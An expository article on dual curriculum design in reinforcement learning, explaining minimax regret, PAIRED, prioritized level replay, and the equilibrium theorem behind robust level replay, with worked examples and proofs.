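# Dual curriculum design and the minimax-regret guarantee of robust level replay

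## Training one agent on many levels: regret, worst cases and equilibrium

Dual curriculum design is a framework in reinforcement learning for choosing the environments in which a single agent trains. Minqi Jiang, Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It treats training as a game between the agent and two teachers, one that generates new environments and one that picks old ones to replay. The framework's best-known result concerns prioritized level replay (PLR), a method from 2020 that stores past environments and returns the agent to the most useful ones. If the agent learns only during replay, and not on newly generated environments, then at an equilibrium of the game its largest shortfall on any environment is as small as any policy could make it. "Shortfall" and "equilibrium" have exact meanings here, taken from decision theory and game theory.

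### Levels, policies and return

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment step by step and collects numerical rewards. Its policy, π, maps everything it has observed and done so far to probabilities over its next action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a reward received t steps in multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Training changes the policy, typically by adjusting the weights of a neural network, to increase the expected return.

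Most environments have settings. Someone has to place the walls and the goal of a maze, or draw the bends of a race track. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a formal object for an environment whose settings remain open, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process (UPOMDP). The idea is simpler than the name. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process has states, actions, rules for moving between states, rewards, and observations that may reveal only part of the state. The underspecified version adds a set Θ of free parameters:

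M = ⟨𝒜, O, Θ, S, T, I, ℛ, γ⟩

Here 𝒜, O and S are the sets of actions, observations and states. I gives the observation that the agent receives in each state, ℛ gives the reward, and T gives the probability of each next state from the current state, the action and the parameters. Fixing one θ in Θ turns M into a single, fully specified environment. That is a level, and Θ is the level space. (The parameters may also change during an episode, as when varying forces push a simulated robot; θ then stands for the whole sequence.) The expected return of a policy on a level is

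U(π, θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The agent receives observations but not θ itself, so two levels that call for different actions may look alike to it.

A designer who can generate millions of levels must choose which ones to train the agent on. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives two reasons this choice matters: agents easily overfit to their training levels, and they stop learning once they master them. Domain randomization is a simple remedy that draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, but useful levels can become very rare among the draws as the level space grows. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, randomly scattered blocks seldom formed walls, while an adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return built mazes with unreachable goals. Methods that automatically choose training levels to suit the agent are called unsupervised environment design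 (UED). In UED, the agent is called the student, and any rule that chooses its levels is called a teacher.

### Three rules for an unknown test level

A designer who must choose a policy without knowing which level it will face is making what decision theorists call a decision under ignorance, in which the possible states of the world are known but their probabilities are not. The oldest rule is to treat all states as equally likely and choose the policy with the best average return. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces it to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from the 1940s, chooses the policy whose worst return is highest. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, and Sinn (1980) credits Jürg Niehans with the same principle in 1948. John Milnor compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy in *Games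 Against Nature* (1951).

Regret is the best return that any policy could get on a level, minus the return that the student gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = maxπ′ U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

The worst-case regret W(π) is the largest value of Regret(π, θ) over all θ in Θ. A minimax-regret policy minimizes W, and R* denotes the minimum.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Policy A heads straight for where the goal usually is. Policy B searches more carefully, so it takes slightly longer on easy levels but does better on hard ones. Some levels are impossible for any policy. The example assumes that A and B are the only policies available, and that the agent cannot tell easy, hard and impossible levels apart in time to switch.

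| Level class | Share of levels | Return of A | Return of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 9% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Impossible | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has the higher average return, 0.900 against 0.882. Their worst-case returns are the same, because both get 0 on the impossible levels. B is better under minimax regret, because its worst-case regret is 0.1, against 0.8 for A.

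The average is sensitive to how the levels are weighted. If two percentage points of the levels move from easy to hard, the policies tie at 0.880. If the three classes get equal weight, instead of the individual levels, B scores higher, 0.567 to 0.333. The standard objection to Laplace's rule is that its answer depends in this way on how one divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much. He shows that no rule can be unaffected by the duplication of states and also satisfy four other plausible conditions.

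Minimax regret ignores duplicate levels, since copying a level doesn't change the maximum. But adding a policy can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a new policy C returns 2.0 on easy levels and 0 elsewhere. The worst-case regret of A then rises to 1.0 and that of B to 1.1, so A now ranks above B. A trained agent's regret is therefore always relative to some class of policies used to define the "best return".

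Wald's maximin rule has a worse problem than ties. Dennis and colleagues give a case with two levels in which one policy returns 0 on both and another returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst return is higher by 1, even though the second policy returns 100 more on one of the levels.

Minimax regret can select the option with the lowest worst-case payoff, so it is not a form of caution. In an example of Jiang's, an ice-cream vendor must order stock before knowing the weather. On a cold, warm or hot day, a small order earns 250, 200 or 150 dollars; a medium order earns 200, 500 or 500; and a large order earns 100, 300 or 750. The medium order has both the best average and the best worst case, but minimax regret picks the large order. The large order never earns more than 200 dollars less than the best order for that day's weather, while the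 medium order earns 250 dollars less on a hot day.

What recommends the rule for training is a theorem of Dennis and colleagues about tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Let every successful return lie between Smin and Smax and every failing return between Fmin and Fmax, and let the gap C = Smin − Fmax exceed the spread within either band. Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then any minimax-regret policy does so too. The proof takes three steps:

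1. The policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret below C everywhere, since it can lose only the spread within a band.
2. A minimax-regret policy must do at least as well in the worst case, so its regret is also below C everywhere.
3. Failing on a solvable level would cost at least C, so it cannot fail on one.

Neither of the other rules has this property. The counterexample for averaging compares a policy that returns 75 and succeeds on every level with five others that average 80 but do not succeed on every level. Changing the weights on the levels does not help, because under any weights at least one of the five averages 80 or more.

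### Mixing policies

In the first example, the student can lower its worst-case regret below that of always playing B by sometimes playing A. If it plays A with probability q, its expected regret is 0.1(1 − q) on easy levels and 0.8q on hard ones. Both equal about 0.089 at q = 1/9, and any other q raises one of them. An agent that remembers its whole history can reproduce this mixture by randomizing its individual actions, so the mixture is still an ordinary policy.

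A teacher that maximizes the student's regret has the opposite problem. If it shows only easy levels, the student plays A and has no regret, and if it shows only hard levels, the student plays B with the same result. If it shows hard levels one time in nine and easy levels otherwise, the student's regret is 0.089 whichever policy it plays. The teacher never shows an impossible level, because no policy could do better there and the regret is zero. An adversary that minimizes return, by contrast, could show only impossible levels.

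Mixing weakens the theorem about success. The mixture has lower worst-case regret than B, but it fails on hard levels one time in nine, where B never fails. The theorem does not cover the mixture because its expected return on hard levels, 0.711, falls between the two bands. A weaker guarantee still holds. Each failure on a solvable level gives regret of at least C, so if every unmixed policy has a fixed return on each level, the chance of failing there is at most R*/C. Here that is 0.089/0.8, or exactly one in nine. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the usual conclusion, that the student at equilibrium is "capable of solving all solvable levels", and "capable" is the right word because a mixed student may still sometimes fail. Mixing also changes the counterexample with the steady policy. Picking one of the five rivals at random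 gives an expected 80 on every level, compared with 75 for the steady policy, and so has lower regret on every level.

### From equilibrium to minimax regret

In a zero-sum game, each player's gain is the other's loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies where neither player can improve its own result by changing its strategy alone. The two mixtures above form a Nash equilibrium. When the teacher plays eight easy levels for every hard one, A and B both average 0.889, so the student gains nothing by switching. When the student plays its mixture, easy and hard levels give equal regret and impossible ones give none, so the teacher gains nothing by switching either.

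There is a small mismatch to clear up. The teacher's payoff is regret, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning student maximizes return and has no idea what its regret is. On any level, return and regret add up to the best possible return, which is not zero. Write Λ for the teacher's distribution over levels. The student's expected regret is

Regret(π, Λ) = E[ maxπ′ U(π′, θ) ] − E[ U(π, θ) ], with θ drawn from Λ.

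The first term, the best return available on a level, does not depend on the student's policy π, so any increase in the second term lowers regret by the same amount. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) uses the same observation to treat the game as zero-sum. In practice, only the teacher needs an estimate of regret, and the student can train as usual.

Now let (π, Λ) be an equilibrium. The teacher cannot raise regret by moving to another level, so Regret(π, Λ) already equals W(π), the student's worst case. The student cannot lower regret by changing policy, so for every other policy π′,

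W(π) = Regret(π, Λ) ≤ Regret(π′, Λ) ≤ W(π′).

The last step holds because an average over levels never exceeds the maximum. No policy has a smaller worst-case regret than π, so π is a minimax-regret policy and W(π) = R*. Every later version of the guarantee for PLR relies on this argument. The guarantee bounds regret rather than return, and the bound is weak when R* is large.

If a single policy is best on every level, R* is zero and the student has no trade-off to make. *SPADE* (2026), a method that rewards an environment designer for a reasoning agent's regret on the tasks it sets, assumes that such a policy exists. Under that assumption, the paper proves that the agent is optimal on every environment in the set at every pure equilibrium (one without randomized strategies). In the maze-like example above, no policy is best on both easy and hard levels, so the bound goes no lower than 0.089.

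### When an equilibrium exists

The argument so far takes an equilibrium as given. Its existence is the business of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If both players have finitely many strategies and may mix them, then

minπ maxΛ Regret(π, Λ) = maxΛ minπ Regret(π, Λ),

with π ranging over mixtures of policies and Λ over mixtures of levels. Strategies that attain the two sides form an equilibrium. Jiang states that every two-player zero-sum game has one, which leaves out the conditions, and they matter.

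Without mixed strategies, the example has no equilibrium. The student can guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 by playing B, while a teacher that must commit to one level before the student chooses cannot force a regret above 0. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this difference the minimax gap. With mixed strategies, both values become 0.089 and the gap closes. Even then, an equilibrium may not exist if the players have infinitely many choices. For example, if each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, any strategy, mixed or not, loses almost certainly to a large enough number, so there is no equilibrium.

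Infinite strategy sets are fine if they are compact (roughly, bounded and including their limits) and the payoff is continuous. A maze on a finite grid with a time limit satisfies the finite version. A track drawn from continuous parameters may not meet the continuity condition, because the return can jump when a gap becomes slightly too wide to cross. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) restricts all its proofs to finite, discrete environments, as does much of this literature.

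An approximate equilibrium still gives a bound. If the student could lower its regret by at most ε and the teacher could raise it by at most δ, the same chain of inequalities gives W(π) ≤ R* + ε + δ.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behavior, so the minimax theorem fails when the players choose weights, as *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. If the student and teacher in the example take turns playing their best responses, they cycle from A to hard levels to B to easy levels and back to A.

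## 2020: a teacher that builds levels and a buffer that replays them

A teacher that maximizes regret needs to know the best return any policy could get on a level, which is unknown for a newly built maze. In December 2020, Dennis and colleagues substituted the return of a second trained agent. They named the algorithm Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), and *PACE* (2026) credits it as the first principled approach to UED. Two months earlier, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel had proposed a simpler method in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). It remembers the levels that a random generator has already produced and sends the agent back to those where it seems to have the most left to learn.

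### How PAIRED builds levels

PAIRED trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the student. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels with the same kind of observations. The adversary is the generator, and it builds each level piece by piece. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level θ.
2. The protagonist, with policy π, and the antagonist, with policy π′, each play several episodes on it.
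3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the gap U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to widen the gap, and the protagonist to narrow it.

No antagonist can beat the best policy for a level, so the gap between the antagonist's and protagonist's returns is a lower bound on the true regret, as Jiang points out. In practice, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return over several attempts, which they found less noisy. If returns on a level depend partly on chance, this estimate can exceed the true regret, because one lucky attempt may return more than the best policy does on average.

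If the goal is unreachable, both agents get a return of 0, so the gap is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for the level. But the gap is also 0 on a solvable level that neither agent has learned to solve, so the adversary can't distinguish a maze that is too hard for now from one that is impossible. This matters most at the start of training. In one variant, the adversary chose what to put on each tile of the grid in turn. Agents trained this way ended up solving mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version in the main experiments. According to Dennis and colleagues, this is probably because an untrained adversary of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, which teach the agents nothing and give the adversary no regret to learn from.

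Among levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, the easiest one gives the adversary the highest reward, provided that the agents' own reward includes a bonus for speed. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step M, with a limit of T steps, gets 1 − 0.9M/T, and an agent that never gets there receives 0. Suppose the limit is 250 steps, the antagonist always finds the shortest path, and the protagonist fails. A maze that takes 10 steps then gives a gap of 0.964 between the two agents' rewards, while one that takes 100 steps gives 0.64. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, the adversary has to look for a slightly harder one. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) presents this as the source of the method's curriculum, in which levels start easy and grow harder without anyone defining difficulty.

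### What PAIRED guarantees at equilibrium

The guarantee comes from treating the adversary and the antagonist as a single player, which picks a level and a policy to play on it and receives the gap as its payoff. On any given level, this player does best with an optimal policy for that level, which makes the gap equal to the protagonist's true regret. The game is then the two-player zero-sum game of the previous section. By the same argument, the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy if the three agents are at a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together.

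The second condition rules out, for example, the equilibrium in which both agents always play policy A, which is best on easy levels but fails on hard ones, and the adversary builds only easy levels. None of the three can gain by changing alone, because A is the better policy on easy levels and the gap between two identical agents is zero whatever the adversary builds. But the protagonist's worst-case regret is 0.8, and mixing A with policy B, which is slightly worse on easy levels but succeeds on hard ones, would reduce it to 0.089. The adversary and the antagonist would gain 0.8 if they switched together, the adversary to hard levels and the antagonist to policy B.

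Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues can still prove that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could copy the antagonist, so the gap at equilibrium is at most zero. The adversary would switch to any level with a larger gap, so the gap is at most zero on every level. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly, as the example with two copies of A shows.

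Together, the two results show how demanding the joint condition is. If the antagonist's strategy does not depend on which level the adversary has built, the protagonist can copy it, so the gap is at most zero. If the adversary and antagonist also cannot raise the gap by acting together, then no policy beats the protagonist on any level, and R* must be zero. Where R* is positive, as in the example, the theorem therefore needs an antagonist that matches its policy to the level, playing A on easy levels and B on hard ones. The proof permits this by treating the adversary and antagonist as one player. In the algorithm, however, the antagonist has the same limited view of the level as the protagonist. Counting the antagonist's best result from several attempts partly compensates, since an antagonist that mixes A and B will often choose the right one at least once.

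The success theorem from the previous section requires an equilibrium, but it also requires the gap between successful and failing returns to exceed the spread within either group. The maze reward does not meet this second condition. Successful returns run from 0.1 to nearly 1 and failure gives 0, so the gap is 0.1 and the spread among successes is about 0.9. In a hard maze where even the best policy gets only 0.2, a policy that gives up has a regret of 0.2. If a policy thorough enough to solve that maze loses 0.3 on some easy maze by searching too long, minimax regret ranks the policy that gives up above it. A smaller speed bonus would fix this. With a reward of 1 − 0.4M/T, and ignoring discounting, successful returns lie between 0.6 and 1, so the gap of 0.6 exceeds the spread of 0.4, and the adversary still gets more reward from short mazes than from long ones.

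### The maze experiments

Each maze is a 15-by-15 grid of tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles to fill. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The agents see only a 5-by-5 patch, so their networks have memory. Dennis and colleagues trained all the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. They compared PAIRED with domain randomization, with an adversary that minimizes the agent's return, and with populations of such adversaries and agents.

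During training, only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer and longer solvable paths, and its agents learned to solve longer mazes than the others did. After training came hand-designed test mazes that no agent had met. All methods coped with the simplest ones, which merely changed the number of blocks. On the two hardest, the success rates were:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
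| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each, so 18% means nine successes from at most five trained agents. The settings for these tests had also been chosen using five validation mazes, one of them another labyrinth. The ranking is still convincing because the other methods almost never succeeded. But an agent that fails the Labyrinth six times in ten is far from solving all solvable levels, whether because training stopped short of equilibrium or because the theorem doesn't cover this reward.

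In two side experiments, Dennis and colleagues changed how PAIRED estimates regret. The first used a population of agents and took the best return minus the average. The second, which needed less compute, used two agents and made whichever was currently better the antagonist. Neither version gives the adversary a fixed partner to coordinate with, and agents trained with either solved shorter mazes than those trained with plain PAIRED and did worse on the test mazes. These results fit the joint condition in the theorem, but they come from only one type of environment.

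The other concerned what the two agents should maximize. The published algorithm rewards the antagonist with the gap and the protagonist with its negative. Each agent's ordinary return would rank its policies in the same order, since neither agent controls the other's score. Ordinary return worked better in the experiments on maze complexity, probably because the other agent's luck adds noise to the gap, but the agents in the table had trained on the gap.

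PAIRED also worked outside mazes. In one test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. A full-strength, return-minimizing adversary drove the robot's return to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. Jaques and Dennis report that an improved version, trained on web pages that the adversary assembled, reached a 75% success rate on standard web-navigation tasks, four times the rate of the strongest curriculum it was compared with.

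### Prioritized level replay

PLR works with any simulator that can produce a level from an identifier, such as a random seed, and reproduce it on request. It needs neither an adversary nor an antagonist. At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly either draws a new level or replays an old one. After the agent plays the level, the algorithm updates the agent's policy using that episode and gives the level a new score.

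The score measures how badly the agent predicted its own return. Agents trained with PPO have a second network output, V, which estimates the return still to come from the current situation s. The prediction error at step k is

δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ),

which is positive when things turn out better than V predicted. For an episode of T steps, the score is

score = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |.

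The inner sum adds up the errors from step t onward, with less weight on later ones. The parameter λ, set to 0.95, controls how fast that weight falls. The absolute value treats better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results alike and stops them from canceling out. This score is usually called the L1 value loss.

A simplified case shows which levels it favors. Let reaching the goal pay 1 and failing pay 0, set γ and λ to 1, and let the agent succeed with probability q and predict exactly q throughout. The inner sum then comes to 1 − q after a success and −q after a failure, so the average score is

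q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

This score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest for levels it solves half the time. Jiang and colleagues based their case for PLR on this pattern. Under their "Value Correction Hypothesis", training keeps returning to levels at the edge of the agent's ability, and that edge moves outward as the agent learns. The score differs from regret, though, because a solvable level that the agent always fails has a regret of 1 here but a score of 0.

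To turn scores into probabilities, PLR first ranks the levels, with rank 1 for the highest score. Only the order counts, so doubling the top score changes nothing. A level's score-based probability is

P_S(i) = rank(i)^(−1/β) / Σⱼ rank(j)^(−1/β),

where β is a temperature. A low β concentrates the probability on the top ranks, and a high β spreads it out.

Scores also go out of date. A level that was hard 10,000 episodes ago may be trivial now, but PLR only finds out by replaying it. A second probability therefore grows with the time since a level was last played. With c for the current episode count and cᵢ for the count when level i last came up,

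P_C(i) = (c − cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − cⱼ).

The staleness coefficient ρ mixes the two:

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i).

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still samples its levels with this formula.

### A buffer of four levels

Jiang and colleagues chose β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 for Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The table applies these values to an invented buffer of four levels, with a milder temperature of β = 1 for comparison.

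| Level | Score | Episodes since last played | P_C | P_S, β = 0.1 | P_replay, β = 0.1 | P_S, β = 1 | P_replay, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2% | 99.90% | 90.1% | 48% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 10 | 10% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 24% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 30 | 30% | 0.002% | 3.0% | 16% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 58 | 58% | 0.0001% | 5.8% | 12% | 16.6% |

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the weight of rank 2 is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The top level gets 99.9% of the score-based probability however many levels the buffer holds, because the weights of all lower ranks add up to less than 0.001. How often the other levels are replayed depends almost entirely on the staleness term, and level 4, with the worst score, comes up more often than levels 2 and 3. Jiang and colleagues report that a greedy rule, which gives the top-scoring level all of the score-based probability, tends to do worse,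 though at this temperature the two rules give almost the same probabilities.

The arithmetic also helps explain why PLR did considerably worse than uniform level sampling with ρ = 0. At β = 0.1, such an agent replays one level almost exclusively until that level's score drops below the next highest. PLR also did worse than uniform sampling with ρ = 1, where scores play no role, and did better only with a mixture of the two terms.

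On Procgen the buffer can hold every training level. When the supply of levels is unlimited, the buffer has a fixed size and PLR needs a rule for replacing levels. It finds the stored level with the lowest replay probability and replaces it with a fresh level if the fresh level has the higher score. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a buffer of the top levels by learning potential, but at a low temperature this is only roughly true. In the table, level 2 has the lowest replay probability. A fresh level with a score of 0.35 would replace it, while level 4 would stay despite its score of 0.05. A fresh level with a score of 0.25 would not be added, although it outscores levels 3 and 4.

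### Results on Procgen and MiniGrid

In Procgen's easy setting, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and is then tested on levels from the game's full range. The hard setting has 500 levels and 200 million steps. Jiang and colleagues trained every agent with PPO and varied the method they added to it. Teacher-student curriculum learning (TSCL) chooses levels by how fast the agent's return on them has been changing. Mixreg and UCB-DrAC alter the training data, for instance by transforming the images, without changing how levels are chosen. The table gives average test returns over the 16 games, as a percentage of the return from uniform sampling.

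| Method | Easy (10 runs) | Hard (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TSCL | 103.0 | 103.9 |
| Mixreg | 113.8 | 110.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | 129.8 | 126.6 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 135.0 |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176.4 | 182.9 |

On the easy setting, PLR alone matched UCB-DrAC, the best earlier method, and combining the two beat either one alone by a wide margin. In the game Dodgeball, for example, uniform sampling scored 1.7, PLR 1.8, UCB-DrAC 5.1 and the combination 10.3.

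PLR's gains averaged 28% but varied across the 16 games, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of them. The test return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish and stayed at 5.5 in Maze. The median gain was about 9%, and without BigFish the average gain was about 17%. Other scoring rules, such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action, helped in some games and hurt in others, so the value loss was the most dependable choice among those tested.

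MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds, has levels of known difficulty, though PLR has no access to that information. As training went on, PLR shifted its replay probabilities from easy levels to hard ones. On the hardest set, which involves hidden keys and blocked doors, it found no useful order for roughly the first 4,000 updates. Even so, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on test levels than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion available.

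### Fresh levels and the missing theory

Original PLR learned from every episode, whether the level was fresh or replayed. The Procgen results give little evidence about whether this was a good choice, because with 200 training levels, only 200 episodes in the whole run could use fresh ones. Jiang describes how the chance of replay rose with the share of levels already seen, so that every episode after the last fresh level was a replay. Fresh levels mattered more in the MiniGrid runs with an unlimited supply, where they made up half of all episodes in one environment and 5% in another. A search over settings had picked these shares because they worked.

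PLR had no theoretical guarantee. The Value Correction Hypothesis explains why its curriculum might help, but not what policy the agent would have once training settled, or how badly that policy could do on levels it rarely met. PAIRED's argument did not apply directly because it requires a teacher that maximizes regret, whereas PLR's curator selected levels by prediction error and its generator did not adapt to the student.

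PAIRED had theoretical support but was hard to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the difficulty of training the adversary. The adversary must make dozens of placements before it gets a single reward, and that reward depends on two agents that keep changing. Its policy also tended to collapse onto a narrow set of designs.

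In a car-racing environment they found a worse failure. The adversary settled on simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. After 5 million steps the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks. At equilibrium the protagonist would do at least as well as the antagonist on every track, so these runs were far from equilibrium. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes such cases to the adversary's incentive to help the antagonist, even though it is supposed to test both agents fairly. Mediratta and colleagues later made PAIRED competitive with changes that included rewarding the networks for keeping their choices varied and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. The slowness therefore came more from the 2020 training procedure than from the idea of a regret-maximizing generator.

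Those fixes did not exist in 2021. PAIRED's published maze agents had trained for 3 billion steps, and PLR would soon outperform them with fewer than 250 million. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), who included people from both teams, attributed the difference to how quickly the teachers adapt. PAIRED's adversary changes only through small gradient updates and is "inherently slow to adapt", while PLR can switch to another level as soon as a score changes. But PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's, so they set out to prove one.

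## 2021: the game with two teachers and its equilibrium theorem

In October 2021, Jiang and colleagues placed PAIRED and PLR in one framework, dual curriculum design, and analyzed it as a game between a student and two teachers. Their main theorem bounds how far an equilibrium of that game can be from an equilibrium between the student and one teacher alone. For PLR, the distance depends on how much of the student's training comes straight from the random generator.

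### A generator and a curator

A dual curriculum has a generator, which produces new levels, and a curator, which picks levels to replay from those already produced. The idea is to combine PAIRED's ability to build levels with PLR's speed. Methods from 2020 and earlier fit into the framework if either teacher may be missing:

| Method | Generator | Curator | Levels the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
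| Domain randomization | Random | None | Fresh |
| PAIRED | Learned, rewarded for estimated regret | None | Fresh |
| PLR | Random | Replays high-scoring levels | Fresh and replayed |

The table lacks a method that combines a learned generator with a curator. Jiang and colleagues filled this gap with Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED).

They also linked replay to fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which an agent practices against past versions of its opponent. A prioritized variant picks those opponents by how often they have won. If a level is the generator's move, a replayed level is one of its past moves, and the curator does the same job as the rule that picks past opponents.

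### The three-player game

The simplest case has one teacher. The student chooses a policy π, the teacher chooses a level θ, and the student's payoff is its expected return U(π, θ). The teacher has a payoff f(π, θ) of its own. Jiang and colleagues call this the base game and consider two kinds of teacher:

- A regret-maximizing teacher has f(π, θ) = Regret(π, θ).
- A random teacher has the same constant payoff on every level.

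The constant payoff is a device for fitting a random generator into a game where every player is supposed to maximize something. A teacher that earns the same whatever it does has no reason to change, so any distribution over levels is a best response for it, including the uniform one. (The paper prints "argmax" instead of "max" in its formula for regret, which would make the first teacher's payoff a policy instead of a number.)

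In the full game, the curator supplies the level for a share p of the training episodes and the generator supplies the rest. Write Λ₁ for the curator's distribution over levels, Λ₂ for the generator's, and f₁ and f₂ for their payoffs. The three players then receive

student: p U(π, Λ₁) + (1 − p) U(π, Λ₂)

curator: p f₁(π, Λ₁)

generator: (1 − p) f₂(π, Λ₂).

Neither teacher's payoff depends on what the other teacher does. The factors p and 1 − p do not affect which levels are best for a teacher, unless one of the factors is zero. In PLR, the curator maximizes regret, the generator is random, and p is the probability of replay.

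The game idealizes PLR by letting the curator choose any level in the level space and giving it the true regret on each one. In practice, PLR's curator can choose only from a buffer that the generator has filled, and the original PLR ranks levels by the L1 value loss, a measure of prediction error. Jiang and colleagues recommended replacing that score with an estimate of regret, because using the L1 value loss over a long run may steer training toward policies with highly variable returns.

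### Theorem 1

The idea of the theorem is to merge the two teachers into one. A single teacher that plays

Λ = pΛ₁ + (1 − p)Λ₂

gives the student exactly the same training levels as the curator and generator did together. If the student had no better policy before the merger, it has none afterward. But the merged teacher may not be playing its own best response, because some of its levels come from a teacher with a different payoff.

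Let D be the largest difference between f₁ and f₂ for any policy and level. The theorem states that if (π, Λ₁, Λ₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the three-player game, then (π, Λ) is an approximate equilibrium of the base game, in which no player can gain more than a certain amount by changing alone. That amount depends on which payoff the merged teacher has:

| Payoff of the merged teacher | Most that any player could gain |
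|---|---|
| p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂ | 2Dp(1 − p) |
| f₁ | 2D(1 − p) |
| f₂ | 2Dp |

The proof of the first line expands the payoff. Leaving out π, which stays fixed, the merged teacher earns

p² f₁(Λ₁) + p(1 − p) [ f₂(Λ₁) + f₁(Λ₂) ] + (1 − p)² f₂(Λ₂).

The bracket holds the mismatched terms, where one teacher's levels meet the other teacher's payoff. Swapping f₂(Λ₁) for f₁(Λ₁) changes the value by at most D, and so does swapping f₁(Λ₂) for f₂(Λ₂). The merged teacher therefore earns at least

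p f₁(Λ₁) + (1 − p) f₂(Λ₂) − 2Dp(1 − p).

Because Λ₁ maximizes f₁ and Λ₂ maximizes f₂, no distribution can achieve a higher value than the first two terms. The possible gain is therefore at most 2Dp(1 − p).

The paper proves the second line differently, by removing the generator's levels and considering how much better the student could do against Λ₁ alone. That improvement depends on how much a policy's return can differ between the curator's levels and the generator's. The paper calls this difference B, although it has already used B for the difference between the teachers' payoffs, called D above.

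The two quantities can differ greatly. In the first section's example, policy A is slightly better on easy levels and only policy B succeeds on hard ones. Suppose both teachers maximize regret, so that f₁ = f₂ and D = 0. Suppose also that out of every nine levels, the curator supplies eight easy ones and the generator supplies one hard one, and that the student plays A one time in nine. This is an equilibrium of the three-player game. The student gains nothing by changing its mixture, and its regret is 0.089 on both easy and hard levels, so neither teacher gains by switching levels. But if the student faced only the curator's levels, it could reduce its regret to zero by always playing A. So π and Λ₁ are not in equilibrium with each other, even though D is zero.

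This gap affects the proof but not the theorem, which concerns the merged distribution Λ. A correct proof of the second line is short. By playing Λ instead of Λ₁, a teacher with payoff f₁ gives up (1 − p)[ f₁(Λ₁) − f₁(Λ₂) ], and

f₁(Λ₂) ≥ f₂(Λ₂) − D ≥ f₂(Λ₁) − D ≥ f₁(Λ₁) − 2D.

The middle step holds because Λ₂ is the generator's best choice under f₂. The teacher therefore gives up at most 2D(1 − p). Exchanging the roles of curator and generator proves the third line.

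### Corollary 1: the cost of random levels

The first corollary applies the theorem to PLR. The curator maximizes regret, the generator is random, and all returns lie in a range of width H. At an equilibrium,

W(π) ≤ R* + 2H(1 − p).

The proof compares π with other policies on the curator's levels alone. Going from the merged distribution Λ to the curator's distribution Λ₁ changes any policy's average return by at most H(1 − p). No policy does better than π on Λ, so none can do better on Λ₁ by more than 2H(1 − p). This holds for the minimax-regret policy, whose regret on Λ₁ is at most R*, so the student's regret on Λ₁ is at most R* + 2H(1 − p). The student's regret on Λ₁ equals W(π), because the curator shows only the levels of highest regret.

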